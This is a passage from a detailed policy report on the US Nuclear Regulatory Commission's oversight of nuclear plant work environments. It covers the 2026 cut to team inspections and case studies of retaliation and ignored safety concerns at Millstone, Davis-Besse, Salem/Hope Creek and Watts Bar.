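The other three commissioners voted to keep the two-year cycle, and the Commission kept it in March 2023. Hanson saw no compelling reason to change something so basic to safety (*Chair Hanson's Comments on SECY-22-0087*, 2022). Crowell thought it was the wrong time to inspect less, because public support for new reactors depended on confidence in the existing ones (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-22-0087*, 2023). Baran pointed out that this was the only routine NRC inspection that examined safety culture (*Commissioner Baran's Comments on SECY-22-0087*, 2023). He also opposed a plan to cut the team's time from 250 hours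 to 180, and the 2024 procedure kept it at 250.

In February 2026 the staff went further and proposed abolishing the regular team inspection. The NRC's top staff official, King (2026), makes the case in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. Inspectors had made 972 findings under the procedure in ten years, more than under any other. Only 12 were "White", one step above the lowest level of safety significance, and none of those 12 came from the team inspection. King also argued that the industry had become safer, since events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% in 25 years and emergency shutdowns had roughly halved.

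This was part of a plan to cut routine inspection hours by 38%. In *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC attributed the cut to better plant performance, new technology, a 2024 law and a presidential order. Under the staff's proposal, resident inspectors would monitor the work environment through their daily reviews or a more thorough yearly review. If inspectors found signs of fear, a regional office could order a special follow-up. King acknowledged that less inspection could delay the discovery of early signs of decline.

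Two commissioners objected strongly to losing the team. Marzano warned that the NRC would be less able to detect a declining safety culture, which often comes before a serious event (*Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, 2026). Crowell thought that counting White findings misrepresented the inspection's purpose, which was to check that a plant could catch its own problems before they became significant (*Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*). Wright also wanted to keep a team, for its "fresh perspective" (*Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*).

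All three supported a compromise that kept the team but confined it to corrective action programs. The Commission adopted it on March 25 (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). NRC's *Other Options Considered for the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program Revision* describes another possibility, in which a full team would inspect every four years and a small team would examine both corrective action and the work environment halfway through. That would have kept a regular review of whether workers were afraid to speak up, without adding hours for the small team.

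In May, the new two-person team had 105 to 121 hours for its visit, according to Obadina and Siwy. The NRC cut the hours further in September to fit the inspection into one week.

### Was the change a mistake?

The argument for less frequent visits is reasonable for corrective action. It takes time to tell whether repairs have worked, and resident inspectors see much of the same paperwork during the year. A plant can also improve enough to need less checking.

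These arguments are much weaker for interviews about whether workers are afraid to speak up. A crew can stop raising concerns within a week of seeing a colleague demoted, so waiting longer doesn't give inspectors better evidence. The interviews also duplicated little, if Baran was right that no other routine inspection covered safety culture. The Commission made them optional but kept the part of the team's work that overlapped most with other inspections.

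The lack of White findings is also poor evidence against the interviews. The NRC has no rule that requires a good work environment, so the team could identify every department where workers are afraid to speak and still have no violation to report. Likewise, fewer emergency shutdowns show that equipment and operators are performing better, but workers can be afraid to speak for some time before anything breaks.

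Resident inspectors could do the interviews well because they know the plant and may already have heard which managers people avoid. But workers may find it harder to be frank with someone they see with their managers every day, and the residents are taking on other work from the regional offices. Some may also need more training. In March 2023 an internal NRC review recommended better training on safety culture for inspectors. It also recommended expanding the special follow-up procedure, which covers only willingness to raise concerns, to include the rest of safety culture.

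The optional review matters more now that the NRC is also documenting fewer minor findings, because one of its warning signs is a documented finding linked to a poor environment for raising concerns. Another warning sign is a lack of improvement in interviews over three consecutive reports, which inspectors can't identify if they never choose to review the topic.

Making the review compulsory again would take little of inspectors' time. At about 12 hours per topic, one review a year at each of the 55 plants would take around 660 hours, or about 16 and a half weeks of one person's time, not counting preparation. It would need no extra hours if it replaced one of the topics that inspectors already follow up, but they would then have to skip something else, such as a recurring equipment fault.

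NRC staff plan to assess the effects of the wider inspection cuts by December 2028. By then, a plant that last had a team inspection in mid-2024 could have gone more than four years without a formal NRC review of whether its workers are afraid to speak.

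## What did Millstone and Davis-Besse show about concerns channels?

Workers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reported serious problems well before managers dealt with them. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum 2017), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes the NRC's 2003 view that Millstone's workers had held back because they feared retaliation, while Davis-Besse's workers had spoken up and seen little done. However, Millstone's workers both feared retaliation and saw little done about the problems they reported.

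### Where the Millstone fuel concern went

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone. Used fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, so workers move it into a pool of cooled water. Unit 1's licence required them to wait 150 hours after shutdown, and the plant's safety studies assumed they would move only some of the fuel. Lochbaum reports that workers often started early and routinely moved all the fuel, which exceeded the design limit of the pool's cooling system.

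George Galatis, an engineer, thought a fuel practice at Millstone broke the plant's licence. A 1999 NRC review describes how the company handled the concern in the early 1990s. The NRC blacked out many of the names in the review, but the engineer who raised the fuel issue is very probably Galatis.

The engineer's supervisor backed him and sent him to meetings about the concern. Someone in the licensing department promised a memo in which the NRC had supposedly approved the practice, but never produced it. A task force that included Eric DeBarba, the vice president for nuclear engineering, met four to six times before one member "got fed up" and stopped attending. Either the engineer or his supervisor then told DeBarba in writing that he might go to the NRC, and suggested an independent review. DeBarba didn't respond. The concern then went to the company's Nuclear Safety Concerns Program and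 to the NRC.

In January 1996 the company's own reviewers concluded that the concerns program was ineffective and that executives had never properly supported it, according to NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996). By then the concern had reached a supervisor, a specialist department, a task force, a vice president and a confidential office. Apparently none of them had to decide by a set date whether the practice violated the licence.

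The NRC was also slow to recognise the problem. NRC chairman Shirley Jackson told a senator in November 1995 that, according to the agency's inspector general, regional staff knew Millstone moved the whole core but didn't realise this conflicted with the plant's safety analysis. Headquarters staff had missed chances to evaluate the practice. In January 1996 Congressman Sam Gejdenson complained to the NRC that inspectors had often assumed the practice was allowed because they had seen it at other plants.

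Lochbaum writes that the NRC knew the practice was unsafe and tolerated it. The inspector general gives a more innocent explanation, but it exposes a problem that honest inspectors can easily have, because someone who has seen the same practice at five other plants has little reason to look it up.

By November 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, had petitioned the NRC, alleging that the company had knowingly violated the Unit 1 licence for about 20 years (NRC, 1996). The NRC later found that the company had moved fuel too early without the necessary engineering analysis, and had twice given the agency incomplete and inaccurate information. It attributed these violations to "careless disregard". These findings support much of what Galatis said, but careless disregard falls short of knowingly breaking the rules. The company had permanently shut Unit 1 by the time the NRC gave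 its final answer to the petition.

### What happened to people who spoke up

In November 1993 Northeast Utilities reorganised its nuclear engineers and demoted two supervisors, though neither lost pay immediately. The NRC review concluded that their safety work had contributed to the demotions, which made them illegal retaliation.

One of them was the supervisor who had backed the fuel concern. He had also worked on a valve called CU-29, which helped seal the containment around Unit 1. The valve had gone 22 years without maintenance, and he concluded that it would leak. But he gave managers two options. They could shut the plant down until someone had assessed the valve, or rely on the exact wording of the licence and keep running until the next refuelling. He later admitted he was "passing the buck". Colleagues asked him to list the option to keep running first, and he agreed.

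After the reorganisation he no longer worked on the valve. It took three years for an engineering firm to test it and find its reliability unacceptable, and for plant staff to vote 17 to 1 that the containment did not meet requirements. Matt Kupinski, an engineering manager, wrote in a later memo that people had been "reluctant and afraid". Anyone judging by the number of reports would have counted the case as a success, because the supervisor did report the problem, but he also gave his managers a way to avoid acting on it.

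In an April 1992 memo, the other supervisor warned that a program to check motor-operated valves lacked money and staff. Within days, he lost responsibility for the program, and nobody told him why. In 1993 he angered a director, Bud Risley, with a memo defending his analysis of some heat exchangers. Kupinski, his boss, said that Risley then told him, "I can make or break you", but Risley denied it.

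### The order of October 1996

By the end of March 1996, all three Millstone reactors were shut down. On October 24, the NRC ordered the company to fix its handling of concerns before restarting any of them. The agency cited an average of 42 allegations a year from the plant. It also cited company reviews going back to 1991, which had found that managers left problems unresolved and tended to punish people who raised them.

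The order was binding, unlike the policy statement the NRC had issued five months earlier, in 1996, but it used that statement's description of a safety-conscious work environment.

The company had 60 days to submit and start carrying out a plan for resolving concerns and preventing retaliation. It had 30 days to propose an independent overseer, whose members could have no previous involvement in the work they would oversee. The overseer had to report to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least quarterly. If a worker brought it a concern, it would encourage them to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC, because it was not meant to become another complaints office. If the worker refused to do either, the overseer would pass the concern to the NRC.

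The NRC approved a firm called Little Harbor Consultants. The firm's contract barred it from other work for Northeast Utilities for a year after the order ended, so that the prospect of future work would not influence its judgment. Northeast Utilities expanded its concerns program from three or four full-time staff to about 25 and set up a panel of employees to monitor the program.

### Did the measures show a recovery?

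According to *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), the company had to pass four tests before a restart. It had to show that workers would raise concerns, that managers resolved them, that the concerns program dealt with any concerns managers had not resolved, and that managers could find and fix departments with a poor environment. Little Harbor graded each test from red to green, with three shades of yellow in between. A red or the worst yellow meant the plant wasn't ready.

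The figures below come from Callan and from NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight of Millstone Station's Employee Concerns* (1999), a transcript in which company managers reported their latest results.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns taken to the company's program | 96 in 1996 | 199 in 1997 |
| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 in 1996 | 74 in 1997 |
| Users who would use the program again | 88% in April 1998 | About 83% in January 1999 |
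| Average age of concerns under investigation | Over 50 days in early 1998 | Under 32 days in late 1998 |
| Departments or groups with open problems | 33 in mid-1997 | 7 in January 1999 |

Taken together, the first two rows show that workers took 1.4 concerns to the company for every allegation they made to the NRC in 1996, and 2.7 in 1997. The ratio was 4.7 in January and February 1998, though two months is a short period. The trend suggests that workers were coming to trust the company more, but the company was also urging them to come forward.

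The number of allegations alone is much weaker evidence. Millstone had more in 1997 than any other US plant, and NRC staff reasonably said this did not prove the environment was poor. When the number fell in late 1998, they cited that as evidence of improvement. Both interpretations may be right, but together they leave it unclear what number would have counted against the company.

Callan noted that the number of problem groups might no longer be a useful indicator, because the company had stopped listing a group if it caught the trouble early. The seven groups still open in January 1999 did not include nine others that managers had just started to examine.

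Little Harbor's interviews were probably the best evidence. Its staff interviewed 239 people in mid-1997 and 298 in February 1998, from every work group and department. According to Lochbaum, 11% of workers in the 1997 interviews knew of colleagues who would not take a concern to the program. By the end of 1998, 89% of workers in the employee panel's survey said they would take a concern to their managers.

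Jackson noticed that requests for confidentiality had risen in late 1998, even though surveys suggested that workers were comfortable speaking openly. Company officials attributed the rise to a reorganisation that would cut the number of managers from about 126 to 58, saying that people who had lost a position wanted privacy. They added that some workers who would once have reported anonymously were now giving the program their names, which would be a sign of trust. Jackson told them to keep monitoring the requests.

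### Retaliation during the recovery

In the summer of 1997, with the order in force and Little Harbor on site, two contractors lost their jobs after raising concerns about the manual for the motor-operated valve program. One of the demoted supervisors had criticised the same program five years earlier. The company reversed the decision and created a board to review discipline in advance. The board handled more than 734 cases in 1998. The oversight did not prevent retaliation, but the company corrected it much faster than it had in the past.

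The NRC acted more slowly, proposing an $88,000 fine on March 9, 1999, more than a year and a half after the two firings (NRC, 1999). Two days later, it announced that it had lifted the order (NRC, 1999).

The NRC was also still dealing with its handling of older cases. Its inspector general had examined complaints about workers the company dismissed in 1996. NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999) describes how NRC staff first decided that discrimination was probable, then changed their minds. Soon after the order ended, the NRC (1999) cited the company for three discrimination violations but did not fine it, because the company had improved since then.

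The argument for lifting the order was that the company no longer needed a full-time overseer. Unit 3 had restarted in July 1998, and Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, reported that the company had kept up its performance without much help from Little Harbor, but still saw "some fragility" in the programs. Billie Garde, a Little Harbor consultant who had often criticised the NRC over retaliation, supported lifting the order but said the workforce had not fully regained its trust. Little Harbor agreed to keep visiting every quarter and to publish its reports, and NRC inspectors kept checking.

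It is hard to know how much the order contributed to the recovery, because the company also replaced its senior managers and could not earn money from a reactor until the NRC let that reactor restart. *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*, by Carroll and Hatakenaka, two MIT researchers who studied the plant for several years, also describes a combination of powerful forces, including "unprecedented regulatory fiat". A company that only added staff to its concerns office shouldn't expect the same result.

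### Reports that went nowhere at Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that boric acid in leaking reactor water had eaten through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving about a quarter of an inch of metal. If that metal had broken, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly, and Lochbaum thinks the accident could have been worse than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979.

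According to the NRC's 2003 comparison, workers kept reporting problems, but the plant left them uncorrected for long periods. This badly weakened the corrective action program. By the standards inspectors use today, staff identified problems, but the plant failed to evaluate and correct them.

Lochbaum blames managers for repeatedly getting in the way of cleaning and inspecting the lid because of the cost and the pressure to restart quickly. A condition report can document a leak, but workers still need time to clean the lid and look underneath. If the managers who control the schedule also decide how to respond to the report, they can put off that work at one shutdown after another.

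The NRC was in a poor position to overrule them. According to Lochbaum, it thought Davis-Besse was one of the safest plants in the region and had moved inspectors' time to other plants. The plant had also misled the agency, and a jury convicted Siemaszko for that deception.

By late 2003 the company had replaced the lid and finished the other repairs, but the NRC kept the reactor shut because the company had not made enough progress on safety culture. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*, an outside firm's survey of the workforce found that only 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, and 67% believed managers wanted to hear them. The survey also found that 21% disagreed with the statement that management did not tolerate retaliation.

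The NRC allowed Davis-Besse to restart in March 2004, on condition that an independent firm assess the plant's safety culture every year for at least five years. It later fined the company a record $5.45 million. At both plants, the shutdown cost far more than the fine, since each owner spent over $100 million on repairs and went at least two years without revenue from the reactors.

### Does the contrast hold?

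Some workers at Millstone were afraid, and managers did punish people who spoke up. But much as with the reports at Davis-Besse, people with the power to resolve the fuel concern knew about it and did not do so.

Millstone's workers also spoke up, taking dozens of allegations to the NRC every year. A large number of defects emerged in 1996, and the agency inferred that some workers had not reported problems they knew about. That is plausible, but some of those defects may have gone unnoticed.

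In 2003, 7% of workers at Davis-Besse said they could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation, according to Lochbaum. This is hard to compare with the 11% at Millstone, because the Millstone question was about colleagues. The Davis-Besse figure also dates from after the discovery, when workers may have been worried about who would be blamed, so it is weak evidence of how they felt in the 1990s.

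The two cases still suggest different remedies. Millstone's workers needed protection from their managers, and an outside overseer could provide some. At Davis-Besse, another way to report the leak would have added one more record of a known problem. Workers there needed someone who could take an unresolved report to people above the plant managers and keep the reactor shut down until the lid was clean.

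## What happened at Salem and Hope Creek?

PSEG Nuclear ran three reactors in New Jersey, two at Salem and one next door at Hope Creek. Some workers there were afraid to raise problems, as at Millstone, and others had seen too many reports lead nowhere, as at Davis-Besse. The NRC increased its oversight in 2004 but did not order a shutdown, so the company had to repair its work environment while running the plants.

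### Harvin's warning and dismissal

Kymn Harvin, who had a doctorate in organisational development, moved from PSEG's corporate offices to its nuclear business in January 2002 to work on the site's culture. On February 26, 2003, the company told her that it had eliminated her position and that her last day would be April 16. On March 18 the company decided to bring that date forward. She raised nuclear safety concerns with management on March 20, apparently unaware of the decision, and on March 24 the company told her that she would leave on March 28. These dates come from *Dr. Kymn Harvin, Ph.D and Safety Concerns* by Arrighi (2005), an NRC enforcement specialist.

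On March 25 Harvin wrote to the chief executive that senior managers paid too little attention to problems employees raised, and that the company was retaliating against her. PSEG hired the law firm Winston & Strawn to investigate. PSEG's employee concerns program also looked into her dismissal and concluded that it wasn't retaliation. In September she went to the NRC.

In late 2003, the NRC began a special review that included more than 65 interviews about the work environment. It had already told PSEG twice that year that the company was weak at finding and fixing problems. In January 2004, it gave PSEG interim results in *Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2004). The NRC had found no serious safety violations, but operators and senior managers had clashed over whether to keep reactors running, and it doubted that management had dealt with the effect on staff.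 It asked PSEG for an in-depth assessment. The request was milder than the chilling effect letter to Palisades in 2026, since the NRC had not concluded that the work environment had broken down.

### What the assessments found

PSEG had already hired the firm Synergy to survey the workforce in December 2003. *Overview of Synergy survey results at Salem\HC* (Meyer, 2004) reports that PSEG was reluctant to release the results and that NRC staff first had to read them at the site. PSEG submitted them to the NRC in May 2004 with two further assessments. One was Utilities Service Alliance's *Salem / Hope Creek Safety Culture Assessment* (2004), done mostly by staff from other nuclear plants. James O'Hanlon led the other, with a team that included former utility and NRC managers.

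| Assessment | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy, December 2003 | Workforce survey | Work environment in the 11th percentile of nuclear sites, concerns program in the 16th |
| Utilities Service Alliance, March 2004 | Five days of interviews, observation and document review | Nine weaknesses and no strengths |
| O'Hanlon's team, February to May 2004 | 190 structured interviews and a review of records | Some hesitancy to raise issues, an ineffective concerns program and poor follow-up on repairs |

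In the Synergy survey, 99.2% of respondents said they would tell their supervisor about a potential nuclear safety issue. Yet roughly nine in ten nuclear sites in Synergy's records had a better overall work environment rating than Salem and Hope Creek.

PSEG's own quarterly surveys had been a clearer warning. Between 75% and 90% of answers were favourable, compared with well above 90% at plants with strong work environments, and the results had not improved much in several years. PSEG didn't ask respondents which department they worked in. The manager of the concerns program had still identified four trouble spots (security, chemistry, operations and engineering), but his presentation to a senior review board contained no recommendations for fixing them.

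O'Hanlon's team found no systemic problem with how managers detected and prevented retaliation, but found that managers had failed to understand how their handling of disputes could frighten people. Between 15% and 20% of staff did not see the concerns program as a viable alternative. Lochbaum reports that only 6% said they couldn't use it without fear of retaliation, so presumably many of the others doubted it would help.

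### How broken equipment discouraged reporting

Hope Creek's emergency diesel generators, which power safety equipment if the plant loses its outside supply, had more than 160 open maintenance reports. Some had been open for longer than a full operating cycle, the period between refuellings. "Many are tired of writing up the same problem over and over," one worker told the Utilities Service Alliance team.

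Workers also had practical reasons not to file reports. Whoever reported a problem would probably have to work on it, so some workers pressed colleagues to file reports for them. Managers expected detailed research before a report and might call one without it "premature".

A pump at Salem failed after managers put off looking for a problem. It was one of several that draw river water to cool the plant's steam system. In May and June 2003, PSEG left inspections of these pumps unfinished over its engineers' objections. Three months later, 26 of 44 bolts were missing from part of the pump. In November, workers found its lower casing lying in the water below. They repaired the pump, but the same parts fell off again a month later. The pump was not safety equipment, but the team thought many of the behaviours behind its failure resembled those at Davis-Besse.

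Workers often explained the delays by saying that managers cared more about production. O'Hanlon's team examined 14 disputed events, and several of them help explain why people thought so:

- In early 2003, exhaust leaked from a Hope Creek diesel generator for an extended period, and an operator went to hospital after inhaling it. Managers gave operators breathing apparatus and left the repair until an outage in March. Workers believed that the repair would take longer than the licence allowed while the reactor was running. Many also believed that a senior manager had threatened to treat anyone who still refused the work as insubordinate.
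- In March 2003 an operator questioned a decision to raise a limit on gas flow at Hope Creek so that the plant could keep running. He said his shift manager told him privately not to ask such questions at a shift briefing.
- In 2002 an operator recommended a power reduction after Hope Creek lost the system that monitored its reactor core. The shift manager overruled him. The operator said that some supervisors then stopped talking to him, and that someone closed his condition report without speaking to him.

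A worker who sees this happen can reasonably conclude that a report will fail whenever the repair would interrupt production.

The operators' account was incomplete, however. The team concluded that none of the 14 events put the plant or the public at risk. In one case, operators had taken too many risks during a shutdown and then resented management's criticism. In another, the chief nuclear officer criticised operators for returning Hope Creek to full power without consulting him, which is hard to see as pressure for production. The team also found no evidence that corporate executives had directly told the site to put production first, though it thought bonuses and business plans might have given that impression.

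The NRC's position was that the plants had operated with a good safety margin. Critics thought the danger was greater. At a rally in March 2004, Harvin quoted someone as saying it was "a wonder there hasn't been an accident there worse than TMI [Three Mile Island]" (Harvin 2004, *Remarks of Dr. Kymn Harvin*).

### What PSEG changed

The NRC finished its review in July 2004 and broadly confirmed its interim results. In August it approved extra oversight, including more inspections, visits by senior officials and quarterly reviews of PSEG's data. The extra oversight would end once PSEG concluded that it had made "substantial, sustainable progress" and the NRC confirmed this, according to the NRC's *Hope Creek and Salem*.

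PSEG said a recovery had started before the NRC's letter. Anderson, in *Prepared Statement by Roy Anderson*, told the NRC that the company had hired him as chief nuclear officer in 2003 because it was dissatisfied with the plants' performance. O'Hanlon's team also blamed former managers for most of the unresolved conflicts. But some of the conflicts occurred under the new managers, including one over a vibrating pump in late 2003, which surprised an operator because the management had already changed.

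The new leadership was unstable at first, with at least four chief nuclear officers between March 2003 and early 2005. Harvin called the departure of one of them, Chris Bakken, a "travesty", though she strongly disagreed with him about restarting Hope Creek (Harvin (2005), in *Statement by Dr. Nancy Kymn Harvin*). In January 2005 PSEG brought in Exelon, a larger nuclear operator, to help run the plants using Exelon's standard methods.

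PSEG trained staff and managers on raising and handling concerns, and set up an executive board to review any discipline above an oral reprimand. It moved the concerns office inside the plant's security fence, added drop boxes, and had the office's manager report directly to the chief nuclear officer. It also tied more than half of the bonus scheme to safety goals. Workers who filed condition reports began to get an automatic email with the outcome and questions about whether the response was timely and would solve the problem.

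The company also promised to publish its progress. PSEG Nuclear's *Assessment Results and Plans for Improving the Work Environment at Salem/Hope Creek* (2004) lists 17 measures, including survey results, requests for confidentiality, overdue condition reports, repeat problems with safety equipment and maintenance backlogs. This was a sensible mix, because better survey scores alone would not have shown that the company was fixing the equipment.

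Progress was uneven. A steam pipe failed at Hope Creek in October 2004. The next month, Lochbaum wrote to the NRC in *Safety Culture Problems at the Salem and Hope Creek Generating Stations* (2004) that holding an upcoming public meeting on the subject amounted to admitting that the "dark ages" of neglect and oppression had existed. In May 2005, the NRC (2005) reported six cases in which PSEG had failed to evaluate and correct problems properly, but no new issues with the work environment.

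### Did PSEG retaliate against Harvin?

NRC investigators took more than 15 months to report on Harvin's retaliation claim. In April 2005 the NRC (2005) told her that it had confirmed her concern about the work environment but had too little evidence of retaliation. She had engaged in protected activity, managers knew about it, and she had suffered adverse actions, but the NRC found nothing to connect those actions to the protected activity.

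According to the NRC, PSEG decided in late 2002 to cut her job, after a consultant found that the nuclear business had too many staff. It eliminated nine staff positions, including hers, and 65 more later in 2003. The decision came before her March 2003 conversation, which helps the company's case, but she had also raised safety issues at a meeting in 2001. The NRC concluded that human resources executives who didn't know about her concerns had moved up her last day. Her pay and benefits stayed the same.

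Harvin replied that the letter contained at least five factual errors. Her response is in Vito and Harvin's *Re* (2004), a file of correspondence that runs to June 2005. She said PSEG had kept paying outside consultants for similar work, and that her recordings of conversations showed a different person had decided to move her last day. The NRC reviewed the evidence again and kept its conclusion, saying that documents were more reliable than a person's memory. This is a fair answer on the contracts, but it doesn't address the recordings, which don't depend on memory. The NRC said only that other evidence put the recorded statements in context.

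Harvin could have been right about the plants even if PSEG had cut her job for financial reasons. The NRC told PSEG that the result did not change its conclusions about the work environment. Harvin had also sued PSEG. The case was still in progress in April 2005, and its outcome is unclear.

### Did the plants improve along with the scores?

PSEG concluded in March 2006 that its improvements were substantial and would last. It then commissioned eight people with nuclear experience to check that conclusion. *Safety Conscious Work Environment Peer Assessment Report* (Levis, 2006) contains their report and the company's figures.

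| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Groups with the most serious problems in Synergy's surveys | 11 in 2003, 4 in 2005, 2 in 2006 |
| Condition reports filed per month | 1,679 in 2003, 2,217 in 2005 |
| Open corrective actions | Down 59% during 2005 |
| Backlog of repairs that workers could do with the reactors running | Down 90% |

Together, the last three rows are persuasive evidence of improvement. The backlog shrank even though workers filed 32% more reports than two years earlier, so a drop in reporting doesn't explain the decline. Repeat repairs also became less common, and in April 2006 PSEG replaced parts of a Hope Creek pump that had probably been the site's best-known long-standing equipment problem. However, the figures came from PSEG, which left some delayed items out of its normal backlog counts.

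The eight reviewers interviewed 87 people individually and held 16 group interviews with 86 people, mostly from groups with a history of poor results. All of the individuals said they would raise a nuclear safety concern, and 94% had no hesitation about raising concerns. Four groups expressed some reluctance: Hope Creek's shift operators, its maintenance and technical trainers, and the chemistry staff at both plants. Operations and chemistry had also been problem areas in 2003. Two of the 16 groups thought the plants had become worse at fixing old equipment problems over the previous year, while six thought they had improved.

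Even the fall in the number of troubled groups is less precise than it looks. One of the two groups left in 2006 had only 11 members, and Synergy based that group's result on three replies. Half of the reviewers were also not complete outsiders, because they had taken part in earlier assessments of the site.

Some people also said they might now hesitate to report injuries, after PSEG disciplined a worker who suffered a head injury while not wearing a hard hat. The reviewers recommended that managers make clear that they punished people for breaking safety rules, not for reporting injuries. They also told PSEG to correct its training material, which confused the two by warning workers that "you may be disciplined for reporting your mistake".

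It is harder to tell whether workers took fewer allegations to the NRC. The agency says it considered the number and nature of allegations before it ended the extra oversight, but its public account gives no figures. The reviewers suggested that PSEG start comparing the concerns it received internally with the allegations made to the NRC.

The NRC sent its own team in June 2006, after an earlier visit in September 2005, and agreed that the improvements were substantial and sustainable. After its mid-year assessment, the agency closed the work environment issue and returned to routine inspections. The evidence for substantial improvement was good, but saying it was sustainable was more of a prediction. PSEG was already planning to hand the discipline board's work to line managers and human resources, and eventually to stop keeping two full-time staff in the concerns office.

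Lochbaum later counted Salem and Hope Creek among the places where NRC intervention had worked and lasted. But in a later retaliation case at the site, a jury awarded $400,000 to Robert Scull, a security manager whom a PSEG contractor had fired after he raised concerns about staffing. According to Utility Dive, the NRC held PSEG responsible and gave it 30 days to explain how it would keep the firing from discouraging other workers from raising concerns.

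## Why did Watts Bar need repeated intervention?

The NRC ended its extra oversight of Salem and Hope Creek after about two years, but TVA's problems have recurred over decades. In 1985, TVA hired outsiders to interview workers at Watts Bar, who were afraid to speak to managers. The NRC issued TVA a binding order on retaliation in 2009, and in 2016 it wrote to TVA about fear among operators at Watts Bar. It issued a second order in 2017 after finding that the plant had not followed the first.

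### The 2009 order

The first order came from two cases at Browns Ferry, TVA's plant in Alabama. According to the NRC (2009), a contractor in the group that checked the plant's work lost his job in June 2005 at least partly because he had raised a safety concern about his manager. In the other case, a maintenance mechanic questioned whether TVA was following its fitness-for-duty program, and managers stopped using him as a temporary foreman.

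TVA chose mediation, and the NRC agreed not to issue a notice of violation or a fine. In return, TVA made ten promises, listed in NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2009), that covered all three of its nuclear plants. The most important required TVA, before punishing anyone at a nuclear plant, to consider whether the action was legal and whether it might discourage other people from raising concerns. If coworkers might see even a justified punishment as retaliation, TVA was supposed to consider how to limit the effect on them. Serious disciplinary action by contractors needed the same review.

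The check on discipline had no end date, but several of the other promises, such as yearly meetings with staff and two independent surveys, ran only until the end of 2013.

### Warnings before 2016

In the 2013 survey, Watts Bar was in the lowest tenth of the industry for its work environment, and its scores had fallen since 2009. Workers wrote 1,203 comments, 82% of them negative. These figures come from *NTD Consulting Group, LLC's Assessment of Tennessee Valley Authority's Evaluation* (2017), a report from TVA's Office of the Inspector General (OIG). The OIG, a watchdog inside TVA but outside its nuclear management, had hired NTD, a firm with nuclear experience, to review what went wrong. For its 2015 survey, TVA switched to a company that had no nuclear experience as far as NTD could discover, and then cited the results as evidence of improvement.

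TVA was also trying to bring a second reactor, Unit 2, into operation. In 2015 an internal team investigated why Watts Bar had been slow to notice problems with its plans for shutting down Unit 1 safely in a fire. In its draft report, the team blamed weaknesses in safety culture. One member told OIG that senior managers feared Unit 2 would not get its licence if the report mentioned this. In the final version, the team blamed "organizational behaviors" instead. At the site vice president's request, the team also dropped a plan to change how the plant's leaders behaved.

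The schedule put pressure on operators too. At a meeting of about 100 people to discuss a 2015 refuelling shutdown, a senior manager told anyone who doubted that the work could be finished in 30 days to leave. One person there took this to mean leaving the company. Another manager announced that operators would lose their "pocket veto", meaning their ability to hold up scheduled work.

### Three complaints and a letter

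In December 2015, after a November incident in the operations department, someone at Watts Bar told the NRC that the plant had a problem with how people could raise safety issues. On January 4, 2016, OIG's hotline received a complaint about a chilled or hostile environment in the same department. Someone also went to the plant's employee concerns program in early January.

On January 11, managers took a senior reactor operator off shift shortly after he raised a safety concern. They said the reason was a performance problem from more than three weeks earlier. TVA's own reviewers accepted this explanation, but NTD and the outside investigators hired by the concerns program thought the removal was retaliation. Even if the managers were telling the truth, the timing was bound to alarm his coworkers, and the 2009 order had told TVA to anticipate that kind of damage.

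Two outside investigators interviewed 45 randomly selected people who worked operations shifts. All 45 knew they were responsible for reporting safety concerns and said they would do so. But 33% were not confident they could raise a safety or quality concern without retaliation, and 66% knew someone who had received a negative reaction for raising an issue. On a scale of one to five, their trust averaged 4.9 for their unit supervisors and 1.91 for the site vice president. Most were willing to question the outage control centre, which manages work during a shutdown, but their comments suggested they would give way if it pushed back.

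The NRC's *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), a chilling effect letter sent to TVA on March 23, concluded that operators did not feel free to use every means of raising concerns because they feared retaliation. The NRC also had information that people outside the control room had improperly influenced and directed licensed operators, and that this had affected how they ran the plant. It had found no serious safety violations. But the senior operator on shift is responsible for directing work on the reactor, and that arrangement does little for safety if the operator is afraid to refuse an instruction from a manager elsewhere.

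The NRC asked TVA to cover six subjects in its plan. Five were the same ones the NRC later set for Holtec at Palisades, and the sixth was an evaluation of how well TVA had carried out the 2009 order.

### What TVA said it would do

In its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016), TVA accepted that some operators were reluctant to raise concerns. By NTD's count, the response listed 51 actions, 25 of them already complete. TVA told the outage control centre that the control room had the final say over the plant. It arranged to survey a tenth of the operations staff every month for a year, and brought in a temporary executive to help workers and managers talk to each other.

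The head of the Unit 2 project became site vice president, and several workers told OIG he was more approachable than earlier managers. His predecessor stayed on as "Senior Site Vice President" to work on planning, which may have made it harder for operators to believe much had changed.

TVA often used the phrase "degraded work environment" where the NRC had written "chilled". NRC rules do not define the phrase, and the people who worked on TVA's analysis of the causes gave OIG eight different definitions. The concerns program's staff let the outside investigators use "chilled" in their interview write-ups only when quoting the person who had complained. NTD concluded that, because of TVA's lawyers, the program could find that a chilled environment did not exist but could not find that one did.

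TVA answered that it had used descriptive language for conditions that had no standard name. A law firm that TVA hired thought the advice of TVA's lawyers was consistent with industry practice. The claim that there was no standard name is a weak defence for the operations department, because the NRC had a name for the condition and what people described in the 45 interviews fitted it well.

In May 2016 TVA told the NRC that the problem was confined to operations, but its own survey data suggested that other departments had it too. Only 34% of the security staff surveyed thought they could raise any problem without fear of retaliation, compared with 50% in chemistry and 55% in maintenance. Some instrument technicians refused to answer any questions.

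### Different accounts of progress

Over the next year several groups checked whether Watts Bar was improving.

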